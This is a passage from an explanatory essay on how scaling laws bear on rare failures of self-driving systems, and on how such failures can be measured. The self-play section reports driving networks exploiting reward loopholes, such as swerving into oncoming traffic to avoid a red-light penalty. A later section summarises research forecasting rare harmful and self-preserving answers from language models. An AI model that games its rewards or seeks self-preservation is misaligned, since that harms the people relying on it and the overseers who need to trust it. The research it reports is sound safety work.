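The objective may also rank scenarios highly when there is nothing left to fix. A model that imitates human drivers will always have a high loss in scenes where drivers behave unpredictably, so these could stay at the top of the list. Averaging over variations doesn't solve this, because it only removes the effect of chance on each scenario's loss. Mobileye could subtract the loss that an ideal model would have in each scenario, but would first have to estimate it.

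Descriptions in words can also be too narrow or too broad. An agent that described Waymo's first construction-zone failures as "planned ramp closures" would have missed the different construction-zone failures that followed a month later. Mobileye says that Meteor deliberately ignores "black swan" events, combinations of rare conditions that will hardly ever recur. That is sensible for training, but it means the method can't reduce the failure rate below the level these events cause.

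A hundred generated versions of one recording are not independent examples, and a generator trained on very few examples of a person lying in the road may draw one badly. Gao and colleagues' tests in different simulators suggest that a model can learn the quirks of artificial images along with the scene.

### Learning more from each recording

Another approach trains the model to predict more from the same recordings. *DriveVLA-W0* trains two large driving models to predict camera images as an additional task. One model represents images as discrete tokens, and the other uses continuous values. A network that predicts how its surroundings will change is called a world model.

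The project trained each design with and without the extra task, on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million video frames. The table gives the change that the extra task made:

| Frames | Distance error, token model | Distance error, continuous model | Collisions, token model | Collisions, continuous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | −3.6% | −19.9% | −2.7% | −12.2% |
| 700,000 | +3.6% | −5.4% | −8.0% | +11.0% |
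| 70 million | −28.8% | −3.7% | −19.7% | −15.9% |

The paper's title claims that world models "amplify" the data scaling law. For distance error, that is true of the token model but not of the continuous one, whose benefit shrank as the data grew. The collision results support the claim a little more. The extra task raised the exponent, measured between the smallest and largest datasets, from about 0.10 to 0.13 in the token model and from 0.14 to 0.15 in the continuous one. But each curve has only three points, the test set has 100 scenes, and the collision check covers short plans, not a whole drive. The gains at 70 million frames amount to about a tenth of a nine.

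Another experiment in the same paper is more relevant to rare cases. The researchers first trained models on a large collection of mostly routine driving, then on a smaller one with harder manoeuvres. Several models that learned only from recorded paths performed worse than if they had skipped the routine driving, apparently because they had become too biased towards its usual actions. The models that also predicted images consistently benefited from the routine driving. So ordinary data can harm performance in difficult situations, and training models to predict images as well seems to protect against that.

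### Self-play

Self-play creates difficult situations in simulation, so developers don't have to wait for them to occur on the road. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment of this kind, done at Apple. One network of 6 million parameters controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. It learned by trial and error, without any human driving data.

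The network drove 1.6 billion km, about 180 times the distance in Waymo's scaling study, in less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the researchers' quoted price of under $5 per million km, this would have cost less than $8,000.

Each simulated driver received rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for collisions, running red lights and so on, with randomly chosen weights for these terms. Some drove cautiously, others often ran red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The network was given only its own reward weights, so it had to cope with other drivers whose behaviour it couldn't predict.

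The researchers also faced a version of Liu and Feng's curse, because routine driving came to dominate the network's training data. They discarded up to 80% of the training samples, dropping those in which the chosen action had turned out about as well as expected. Because this prunes a nearly fixed share of the data, it probably speeds up learning by a constant factor without changing the exponent.

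Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, cars had to merge from several highway lanes into one. After 10 billion steps of experience, cars in the far-left lane sometimes merged successfully, and after 100 billion, every car did in all 100 trials. A single rare situation follows the same pattern in Hutter's model.

In a long test, the fully trained network drove an average of 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. But for this test they reduced the random noise in the cars' movements, let the network act more often and set every driver to put safety first. The result shows how rarely careful copies of one driver collide with each other, whereas a car on a real road would also meet people.

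The network did much worse in other traffic. On 44,097 short scenes from Waymo's recordings, with simple software driving the other cars, it had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged that only five were both avoidable and the network's fault. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so five collisions amount to one in less than 900 km, over 3,000 times the incident rate in the long test. The comparison is harsh on the network, because the scenes are likely to be busier than average and perception errors in the recordings contributed to some of the five. But it is a good reason not to quote the 3 million km as an expected crash rate.

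In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained self-play drivers for 100 billion steps and measured at-fault collisions throughout. The drivers had almost none among copies of themselves, but collided about ten times as often in unfamiliar traffic that followed simple rules for keeping its distance. More training against copies of themselves made little difference to this higher rate, which did not fall steadily.

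Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's random reward weights with narrowing the gap. Their own drivers in that test trained without random weights and for only a tenth as many steps. Still, random weights are not enough by themselves. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used them when they tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. Their better network collided in 2.2% of the Waymo scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow's.

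The Tartu networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on much less simulated driving, so this isn't a fair test of the original claim. The amount of driving alone doesn't explain the results, because the network trained on 630 simulated years collided in 4.3% of the scenes, about twice as often as a network of a different design trained on 57 years.

Some failures came from the rewards. The simulator drew a red light as a line across the approaching lane and penalised cars for crossing it, so the network sometimes swerved around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. Most of the others occurred because training and the test had different rules for cars already past the line.

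The give-way lines also had little effect on the network's driving. It had no collisions in 63 test scenes at junctions, but when Sisask and colleagues hid the lines, its behaviour changed in only one scene. At crosswalks, it drove in front of a moving pedestrian 15% of the time. Longer training might fix the crosswalk behaviour, but it is unlikely to remove a loophole in the rewards, because a better learner may exploit the loophole more often.

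Human data could supply the driving conventions that self-play misses. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and rewards the network for behaving like a model of human drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combines about 63 years of simulated driving with as little as 30 minutes of human recordings. If so little is enough, the shortage of real data matters less for planning.

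Ordinary data still matters for perception. Gigaflow gives its network the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with some noise and some objects hidden, but no camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say it is too early to make claims about real roads. Rowe and colleagues are trying to add camera images with a simulator that renders them fast enough for self-play. Reinforcement learning needs too much experience to train the large networks that process images, so they use DAgger instead. Their results in extreme scenarios got worse, so it is too early to say that this approach reduces rare failures.

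### Two systems instead of one

Redundancy adds a second system to cover for the model when it fails. Suppose a car has two channels, such as two separate perception systems, that each miss a hazard once in 10,000 cases, and the car is in danger only if both miss it. If the failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million cases, which is a 10,000-fold reduction without any new training data.

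Independence is a very strong assumption. If the second channel shares just 1% of the first one's failures, both fail in about one case in a million, which is 100 times as often. More generally, if each channel fails with probability p and a share c of the failures is common to both, they fail together at a rate of about

cp + p²

| Share of failures in common | Each channel fails once in 10,000 | Each channel fails once in 100,000 |
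|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 99 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Cutting both channels' failure rates tenfold cuts joint failures a hundredfold if the channels fail independently, but only about tenfold if they share 1% of their failures. The scaling exponent doubles only until shared failures dominate, as with a robot that retries. After that, halving the fraction of failures they share helps as much as halving both channels' failure rates.

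Two channels can fail together even when nothing connects them, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose both work perfectly except in one situation in 10,000, where each has an independent 50% chance of failing. Each then fails once in 20,000 cases. Multiplying those rates predicts a joint failure once in 400 million cases, but the channels would actually fail together once in 40,000.

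Two networks trained on the same recordings are especially likely to fail together on rare hazards, where the car needs a backup, because both lack examples of the same hazards. A second copy of the same software adds almost no protection. A radar and a camera are a better pair because they work on different physical principles, though heavy spray can affect both, and an error in a map can cause errors in every system that relies on it.

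Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid driver that uses a cautious rule-based planner and switches to the self-play network when every option the rules produce would crash the car, take it off the road or get it stuck. On a test of mostly routine driving, the rule-based planner scored 97.9 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, the network 91.5 and the combination 98.4. The combination therefore removed about a quarter of the rule-based planner's shortfall, whereas two planners that failed independently and always covered for each other would have removed over 90% of it.

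On a smaller set of unusual scenes, the combination did better, scoring 97.5 compared with 91.3 and 90.0 for its parts. These scores don't measure how many failures the two share, because the network takes over only when the rule-based planner detects a problem. If that planner wrongly classifies its path as safe, the network isn't used, so the backup's value depends on how reliably the planner detects problems.

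### Stopping, asking for help and staying away

The simplest backup is to stop. A car that notices it can't handle a situation can pull over, which turns a possible crash into a delay. Suppose the model fails with probability p, the car notices a share d of those failures in time, and stopping causes harm in a share h of cases. The rate of harmful failures is then

p × [(1 − d) + dh]

With p at one in 10,000, d at 90% and h at 1%, the failure rate is about one in 92,000, an improvement of almost one nine. Better stopping places can't lower this much further, because the car doesn't detect most of the remaining failures. Raising d to 99% lowers the rate to about one in 500,000.

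The main difficulty is detecting unfamiliar cases. The weather model trained without strong cyclones confidently predicted a moderate one instead, and a driving model may be equally confident in situations missing from its training data. Engineers can lower the threshold for treating a case as unfamiliar, but the car then makes more needless stops. If the car in this example also makes one needless stop in every 1,000 cases, and each carries the same 1% risk, those stops cause about as much harm as all its remaining failures.

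The risk of a stop depends on where it happens. Stopping on a quiet side street is nearly harmless, but a Waymo that stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge contributed to a crash.

Remote staff can shorten or prevent a stop by telling the car how to proceed. This works for slow problems such as a blocked lane or a confusing closure, but not when a child runs into the road. Someone might need ten seconds to look at the video and answer, and a car at 30 mph travels about 130 metres in that time, so it has to slow down or stop before requesting help. Remote staff can also be wrong: a Waymo reportedly drove past a school bus on a remote worker's advice.

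Cars also have to ask for help less often as a fleet grows. Waymo's cars drove 92 million miles in four cities in the first half of 2026. If each car asked for help once every 1,000 miles, staff would answer about 500 requests a day. At ten times the mileage, the company would need ten times the staff unless the cars asked less often.

Restricting the operating domain avoids a hazard altogether. If half of a system's failures occur on 5% of its miles, and the company can identify those miles, leaving them out cuts the failure rate per mile by 47%. This requires no retraining and can take effect the same day. Waymo did this when it took its cars off freeways and roads at high risk of flooding.

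A smaller domain can also make learning easier. Sisask and colleagues train their network on the map of Tartu because they want to drive there, and they argue that a nearly perfect map is realistic for one city with 436 km of lanes. But the network did worse elsewhere. On another simulator's roads, it often stopped in the middle of tight turns, perhaps because it had never trained on turns like those.

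Restricting where, how fast or in what weather a vehicle drives only helps with hazards that depend on those conditions. Avoiding snow keeps it off icy roads, but a motorcyclist can fall on any street, and roadworks can appear overnight within the permitted area. No published count shows that a city without freeways or snow has few enough possible situations for error to decline exponentially, as it does in Hutter's model.

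The boundary can also fail, as it did when a routing error sent the Waymo near the Golden Gate Bridge onto a freeway. And people who need to travel on excluded roads or in excluded weather still have to drive themselves, so restrictions that lower the company's failure rate may not lower the rate for everyone on the road.

### Steeper curves, lower curves and avoided cases

These remedies act on different parts of the scaling formula. In the table, the constant is the a in aX^(−α).

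| Remedy | What it mainly changes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on an ever smaller, better-chosen share of the data | The exponent, counted in examples used | Scoring methods that fail when little data remains |
| A second, independent system | The exponent, which doubles | Failures that both systems share |
| Targeted data and scenario boosting | The constant, one scenario at a time | Failures that nobody has found or described |
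| Predicting images as well as paths | The constant, and perhaps the exponent slightly | Small and uneven measured gains |
| Self-play | The amount of experience available | A floor set by the simulator and its rewards |
| Stopping and remote help | The constant | Failures that the car doesn't notice |
| A narrower operating domain | How often the hazard occurs at all | Hazards that can appear anywhere |

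At realistic scales, a lower constant may be at least as valuable as a larger exponent. Halving the constant immediately halves the failure rate. Getting the same improvement from ordinary data takes four times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, 32 times as much with 0.2, and about 40 times as much with Li Auto's 0.188. A simple fix that lowers the constant is therefore more useful when the exponent is small.

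Raising the exponent from 0.2 to 0.25, as ideal selection would for β = 1.25, takes much longer to help. With ten times as much data, there would be only 11% fewer failures than at the old exponent, and there would be half as many only after the data had grown a millionfold. A developer choosing between the higher exponent and a backup that halves failures today should take the backup, because the data is unlikely ever to grow that much.

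Reductions in the constant can also be combined. Four remedies that each cut failures to a third would together cut them by a factor of 81, or 1.9 nines, if each worked equally well on the failures the others left. They probably won't, because targeted data, a second network and a fallback stop all work best on failures that somebody can recognise, so the remaining failures will tend to be the ones that all of them miss.

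## How can anyone measure a very rare failure?

The failures that none of these remedies prevent are also the hardest to count. Measuring a failure rate by running the system and waiting for it to fail takes a very long time for deaths on the road, even with thousands of cars. Engineers can shorten the wait in several ways, but all of them depend on the danger already being present in the test, the simulator or the data.

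### The rule of three

Suppose a car has a small probability p of failing on each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it drives N miles without failing is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−pN). To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

e^(−pN) = 0.05, so pN ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/N

After N trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a robot that succeeds in all 20 of its attempts, the rule gives an upper bound of 15%, close to the exact bound of 14%.

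A fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles, which is close to the recent human rate. For the 2025 rate of 1.10, the distance is 273 million miles.

Waymo's cars have driven almost exactly that distance without a driver, 271 million miles, but the rule applies only if there were no fatal crashes. After one fatal crash the upper limit rises to about 4.7/N, and after three to 7.8/N. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, the upper limit on its rate of fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the human death rate. If all three were fatal, the limit is 2.9 per 100 million miles. So Waymo's mileage isn't yet enough to show directly that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, although its injury record makes that likely.

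### RAND's mileage estimates

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates the mileage needed to answer this question and two harder ones. For example, measuring a rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events, because a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, observing 96 deaths takes 8.8 billion miles.

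| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car with a 20% lower rate is better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

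The last row allows a one-in-five chance that the test misses a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing a car.

At Waymo's early-2026 pace of 92 million miles in six months, driving 275 million miles takes 18 months, and driving 11 billion takes 60 years. Test fleets therefore cover miles faster than RAND assumed, but most of Waymo's miles came from a service that was already carrying the public, so the argument about what a company can prove before release still holds.

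A large improvement is much easier to demonstrate than a small one. By an exact version of RAND's calculation, a car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive about 580 million miles to demonstrate an improvement, a distance Waymo could cover in under two years at its current pace. Measuring that car's death rate to within 20% would still take 44 billion miles, because its fatal crashes would be rare.

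These figures also treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known. As Kalra and Paddock point out, it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries are missing from official records. Allowing for this uncertainty would raise the required mileage further.

### Why a scaling law is hard to fit in the tail

To fit a scaling law to deaths, researchers would need the death rates of several versions of a system, each trained with a different amount of data. Even two versions are hard to compare. Say the old version has x fatal crashes and the new one is expected to have x/2 over the same distance. The standard error of the difference is √(x + x/2). For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 95% confidence level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

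x/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5x), so x ≈ 47

The comparison requires about 50 events from the old version and 25 from the new one. If the old version's rate is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, each version would have to drive about 4 billion miles, which would take about 22 years at Waymo's pace in early 2026.

Injury crashes are common enough to compare. At its rate up to December 2025, Waymo would have 47 of them in 66 million miles, which it drives in four or five months. But since other drivers cause most of these crashes, even a large improvement in Waymo's own driving might barely change the count.

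Even a successful comparison would give only a rough estimate of the exponent. If the count falls from 50 to 25 after a tenfold increase in training data, the best estimate of the exponent is 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.51. Another tenfold cut in the failure rate could therefore require between 90 times and 60 billion times as much data. A power law also fits any two points exactly, so checking the shape of the curve or finding a floor requires testing more versions. Testing five versions for 4 billion miles each would take 20 billion miles, and more if the later versions were safer.

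In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) at Mobileye argue that testing has to start again after any change to the planning software, because the change may have introduced a new failure. They propose a target of one death per billion hours and calculate that demonstrating it would take 30 billion miles. But 30 billion miles is the average distance to a single death at that rate, so the rule of three would require 90 billion.

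If a company with Waymo's mileage updated its software every month, each version would drive about 15 million miles. If a version had no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate from those miles alone would be 20 per 100 million miles, 18 times the human rate.

Discarding all the miles driven before an update is too strict, because most updates leave most of a car's behaviour unchanged. But it is hard to decide how much those miles should count, because retraining a network can change far more than its developers intended. In one experiment described earlier, extra training doubled a driving model's rate of pedestrian collisions.

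### The classic limits on testing

Aviation engineers had already faced this problem by 1993, when Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

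Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, the closest equivalent to scaling laws in traditional software engineering. Engineers test a program, fix each bug they find, and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.08% after six stages of repair. On a curve fitted to these results, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value, and the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 fixes.

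But by then the remaining bugs would be extremely rare. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last necessary bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Running tests faster than real time helps with slow systems, but even at 1,000 times normal speed, a system with one input a minute would need 19 to 66 years of testing.

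More training data might fix many of a driving model's failures at once, without anyone having to find each one. But to check that it had, someone would still have to observe failures at the low rate the curve predicted.

Engineers often calculate very low failure rates by multiplying the failure rates of redundant systems. Butler and Finelli object that this assumes the systems fail independently, and that confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the overall failure rate directly.

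Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered other kinds of evidence, including models of a system's structure and a record of good engineering practice. They argued that combining them supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims of ultra-high reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

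Butler and Finelli define ultra-high reliability as at most one failure per 10 million hours. At 30 mph, human driving causes about one death per 3 million hours, so a car three or four times safer would be in that range. Cars are easier to test in large numbers than the systems NASA had in mind. Butler and Finelli wrote that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies, whereas Waymo has thousands of cars on the road.

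### Starting from prior evidence

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine test results with other evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it as test miles accumulate. Without useful prior evidence, test miles support only modest predictions. If every failure rate is equally likely under the prior, a car that has driven a million miles without failing has only a 50% chance of driving another million without failing.

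An optimistic prior can make almost any system look safe. One response is conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) review in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs.

For example, suppose engineers can justify 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate H, but can say nothing about the other 10%. The most pessimistic prior puts that 10% just above H, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. After N miles without a death, the odds that the car is safer than human drivers are

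(0.9/0.1) × e^(0.9HN)

Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 75 million miles instead of 273 million. If the engineers can justify only 50% confidence at the start, it takes 297 million miles and the prior saves nothing. If they can justify 95%, they need no test miles. Most of the work is therefore in justifying the initial confidence.

Zhao and colleagues say that finding suitable priors for automated vehicles remains an open problem. The record of an earlier software version is a natural candidate, provided the new version is no worse. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain part of dependability claims because some uncertainty is inevitable.

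A small doubt can greatly raise the estimated failure probability. If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a million uses, but cannot rule out any failure probability in the remaining 1%, the worst-case average failure probability is just over 1%. A prior can also miss the same hazard as the test. If the hazard is absent from both the earlier record and the new test miles, the calculation will make the engineers more confident without giving them any evidence about that hazard.

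### Testing by type of scenario

Developers can also create dangerous situations on a test track or in a simulator instead of waiting for them. To get an overall failure rate, they multiply the failure probability in each type of scenario by how often that scenario occurs, then add up the results. If another car cuts in dangerously close once every 10,000 miles, and the car under test crashes in one of every 1,000 such cases, this scenario causes one crash per 10 million miles. Observing about 50 of these crashes would take 50,000 tests or 500 million miles of ordinary driving.

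This sum is only as accurate as its list of scenarios and their frequencies. If a scenario isn't on the list, it adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is. If close cut-ins are ten times as common as the developers think, the crashes they cause will also be ten times as common as estimated.

Zhao and colleagues also show that scenario tests don't always find failures faster than ordinary driving does. Suppose a company divides its tests equally between 100 types of scenario. A type that makes up 0.1% of driving gets ten times its natural share of the tests, but one that makes up 20% gets a twentieth of its share. If the failure is in the common type, ordinary driving finds it sooner. The failures that scenario tests find may also matter little. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000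 years of use.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same idea to single simulated drives. The simulator generates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, and a correction factor, or weight, removes the exaggeration from the result. If f(x) is the real probability of conditions x and g(x) is their probability in the altered simulator, the estimated failure rate from n runs is

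(1/n) × Σ [f(x_i)/g(x_i)], summed over the runs that fail

Consider a simulator in which the car ahead brakes hard in one run in 1,000, and the car under test crashes in one of every 1,000 of those runs. It never crashes otherwise, so the true crash rate is one in a million. Ordinary simulation takes about 100 million runs to produce 100 crashes, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%. Importance sampling does it in 200,000:

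1. The tester alters the simulator so that the car ahead brakes hard in half of the runs.
2. Each hard-braking run gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002.
3. Among 100,000 hard-braking runs, there are about 100 crashes.
4. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/200,000, or one in a million.

This 500-fold reduction depends on the tester guessing correctly where the crashes occur. If the car also crashes in two of every million ordinary runs, for a reason nobody has thought of, the true rate is three in a million. The altered simulator still includes 100,000 ordinary runs, but there is an 82% chance that none of them ends in a crash. In that case, the estimate stays at one in a million with a small apparent error, and the tester has no sign that two thirds of the risk is missing.

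Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn about this kind of underestimate in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. When engineers can't analyse a system's internal logic, they often use an automatic search to decide which conditions to exaggerate. If the search finds only some of the dangerous conditions, the standard checks may still look fine.

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound instead. They train a neural network to draw a boundary around all the dangerous conditions, even if it also takes in some safe ones, and measure the probability of falling inside it. An inaccurate network then overestimates the risk rather than underestimating it. This is guaranteed only if making a dangerous situation more extreme in every respect never makes it safe. That seems reasonable for following distance and speed, but less so for traffic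 in general, where a car that cuts in faster may be out of the way before it can be hit.

Testers can also change conditions throughout a drive, not just at the start. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) treat the environment as an opponent that gradually learns which moves lead to failure. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and failed about once in 250 attempts. Their method settled on the right failure rate after 552 attempts on average, compared with 19,306 for ordinary simulation. Its attempts were longer, though, so it reduced the number of simulated steps about ninefold instead of 35-fold.

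### Dense reinforcement learning

Altering every step becomes a problem in long drives, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. A 30-second scenario with ten steps a second has 300 steps. If each step's weight were 1.05, the run's weight would be over 2 million, and if each were 0.95, it would be about one five-millionth. A few runs with very large weights could then determine the estimate.

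Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper in *Nature*, deals with this by altering only the safety-critical moments. It trains the simulated drivers around the car under test on data that leaves out uneventful moments and joins up the safety-critical ones, so that the drivers learn when a dangerous manoeuvre is likely to cause a crash. The rest of the time they drive normally, with a weight of 1. Liu and Feng's theorem about ignoring the gradients from ordinary examples rests on the same idea.

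Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on physical tracks with simulated traffic around it, and reported that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same speedup applied to RAND's 8.8 billion miles, the test would require between 88,000 and 8.8 million miles.

The speed-up is relative to waiting for crashes in the same simulated traffic, so it doesn't make that traffic more realistic. The simulated drivers can learn to cut in at the worst moment, but they can't drop a mattress from a lorry if the simulator has no mattresses. That hazard has zero probability in the simulator's version of f(x), so reweighting can't correct for its absence.

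### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator's probabilities may be badly wrong even for the hazards it includes. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict vehicles' acceleration and how much it varies, then measured how far real vehicles departed from the predictions. Many simulators assume that these departures follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). On average, departures of more than five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as a Gaussian implied.

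Chen and colleagues fitted a distribution with a heavier tail, and the ratio of observed to predicted extremes averaged 0.88. In a traffic simulator, it produced crash rates consistent with real statistics. But the Gaussian's shape may not explain all of its error. For Waymo's data, their fitted formula puts about 3% of accelerations more than five standard deviations from the prediction, close to the 4% maximum possible for any distribution. In another dataset it puts about 20% there, which is impossible if the standard deviations are right. So the network probably underestimated the standard deviations in at least some datasets, which would make any Gaussian look less accurate than it is.

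Checking a simulator against real driving takes real data. Zhao and colleagues give a made-up example in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%. The first simulator's near-miss rate differs too much from this to pass their test, but an improved one passes, with 95% confidence that the two estimates are within two percentage points. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a sampling error of about 0.15 points either way.

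With the two-point tolerance included, however, the real rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.0%. The 500 road scenarios alone give a range of about 1.8% to 5.0%, so adding the simulations doesn't lower the upper limit. More simulated runs reduce the sampling error but not the difference between the simulator and the road. For a failure rate of one in a million, a tolerance of two percentage points would be useless, and establishing a much smaller one would require an enormous amount of road data.

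A simulator that is realistic enough to test one version of the software may not be realistic enough to test the next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a new version that, once in 100 million cases, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old version never did this, so nobody had reason to check whether the simulated drivers would react as real ones do.

### Near misses as a proxy for crashes

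Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. The crash rate is the rate of dangerous encounters multiplied by the share of them that end in a crash. If a car has a dangerous encounter every 1,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of them ends in a crash, it takes about 50,000 miles of driving to record 50 encounters and about 50 million to record 50 crashes.

Using near misses to compare two versions assumes that the same share of dangerous encounters ends in a crash in both. If an update halves the number of dangerous encounters but one in 300 now ends in a crash, up from one in 1,000, the crash rate rises by two thirds even though the proxy improves. Measuring the share again requires counting crashes, which the proxy was meant to make unnecessary.

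Waymo's record shows such a share changing, with injury crashes as the proxy for serious ones. In its human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes up to June 2026, so the human share would have predicted about ten serious ones, but there were three. One reason may be that Waymo's many rear-end collisions are milder on average. Here the proxy overestimated the number of serious crashes, but it could just as easily have underestimated it.

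Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the relation between near misses and crashes holds in difficult, rare cases. A car that fails to detect a person lying in the road won't brake or swerve at the last moment, so it may have no near misses of that kind before its first crash.

### Extrapolating from the most extreme cases

Extreme-value theory is a branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Researchers can therefore fit a curve to the most extreme cases they have seen and extend it to cases they haven't.

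Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used this approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to predict whether a language model would do something harmful, such as explain how to make a dangerous chemical, somewhere among tens of thousands of requests, after testing it on only hundreds. A request that the model refuses still has some small probability of getting a harmful answer. That probability gives much more information than a single pass or fail:

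1. For each test request, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer, either from the model's own word probabilities or by generating many answers.
2. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. They extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the worst of n requests, and convert it back to a probability.

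The line implies that −log p falls as a power law in the number of requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast is then about one in 460 for the worst request in 10,000, and about one in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

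Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed by far more. Forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted one distribution to all the requests was too low 72% of the time. Like the Gaussian driver models, this method mostly reflected ordinary cases.

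In a more realistic but smaller test, the researchers generated whole answers and checked them for key information. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. They also used the method to forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions, with similar success. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior elsewhere.

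This is the best evidence that failures too rare to appear in a test can still follow a predictable curve. But the curve relates the worst case to the number of requests for a fixed model, so it isn't a scaling law for training and can't predict how much safer a model would become with more data. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of about 1,000. The test requests also always came from the same source as the ones being forecast, whereas people who try to misuse a model change their requests when an attempt fails.

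For driving, engineers could fit the same kind of curve to how close cars come to each other. The closest encounters would need to be milder versions of the crashes they want to predict. Very short following distances may well help predict rear-end collisions, but not crashes caused by a wheel coming off an oncoming lorry. If the sample contains no such event, the curve will fit the data just as well despite leaving out that risk.

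## What does this imply for forecasts of when very high reliability arrives?

Predicting a date from a scaling law also requires a forecast of how fast data or compute will grow. The date depends heavily on the law's exponent and floor, which nobody has measured for rare failures.

### From an exponent to a date

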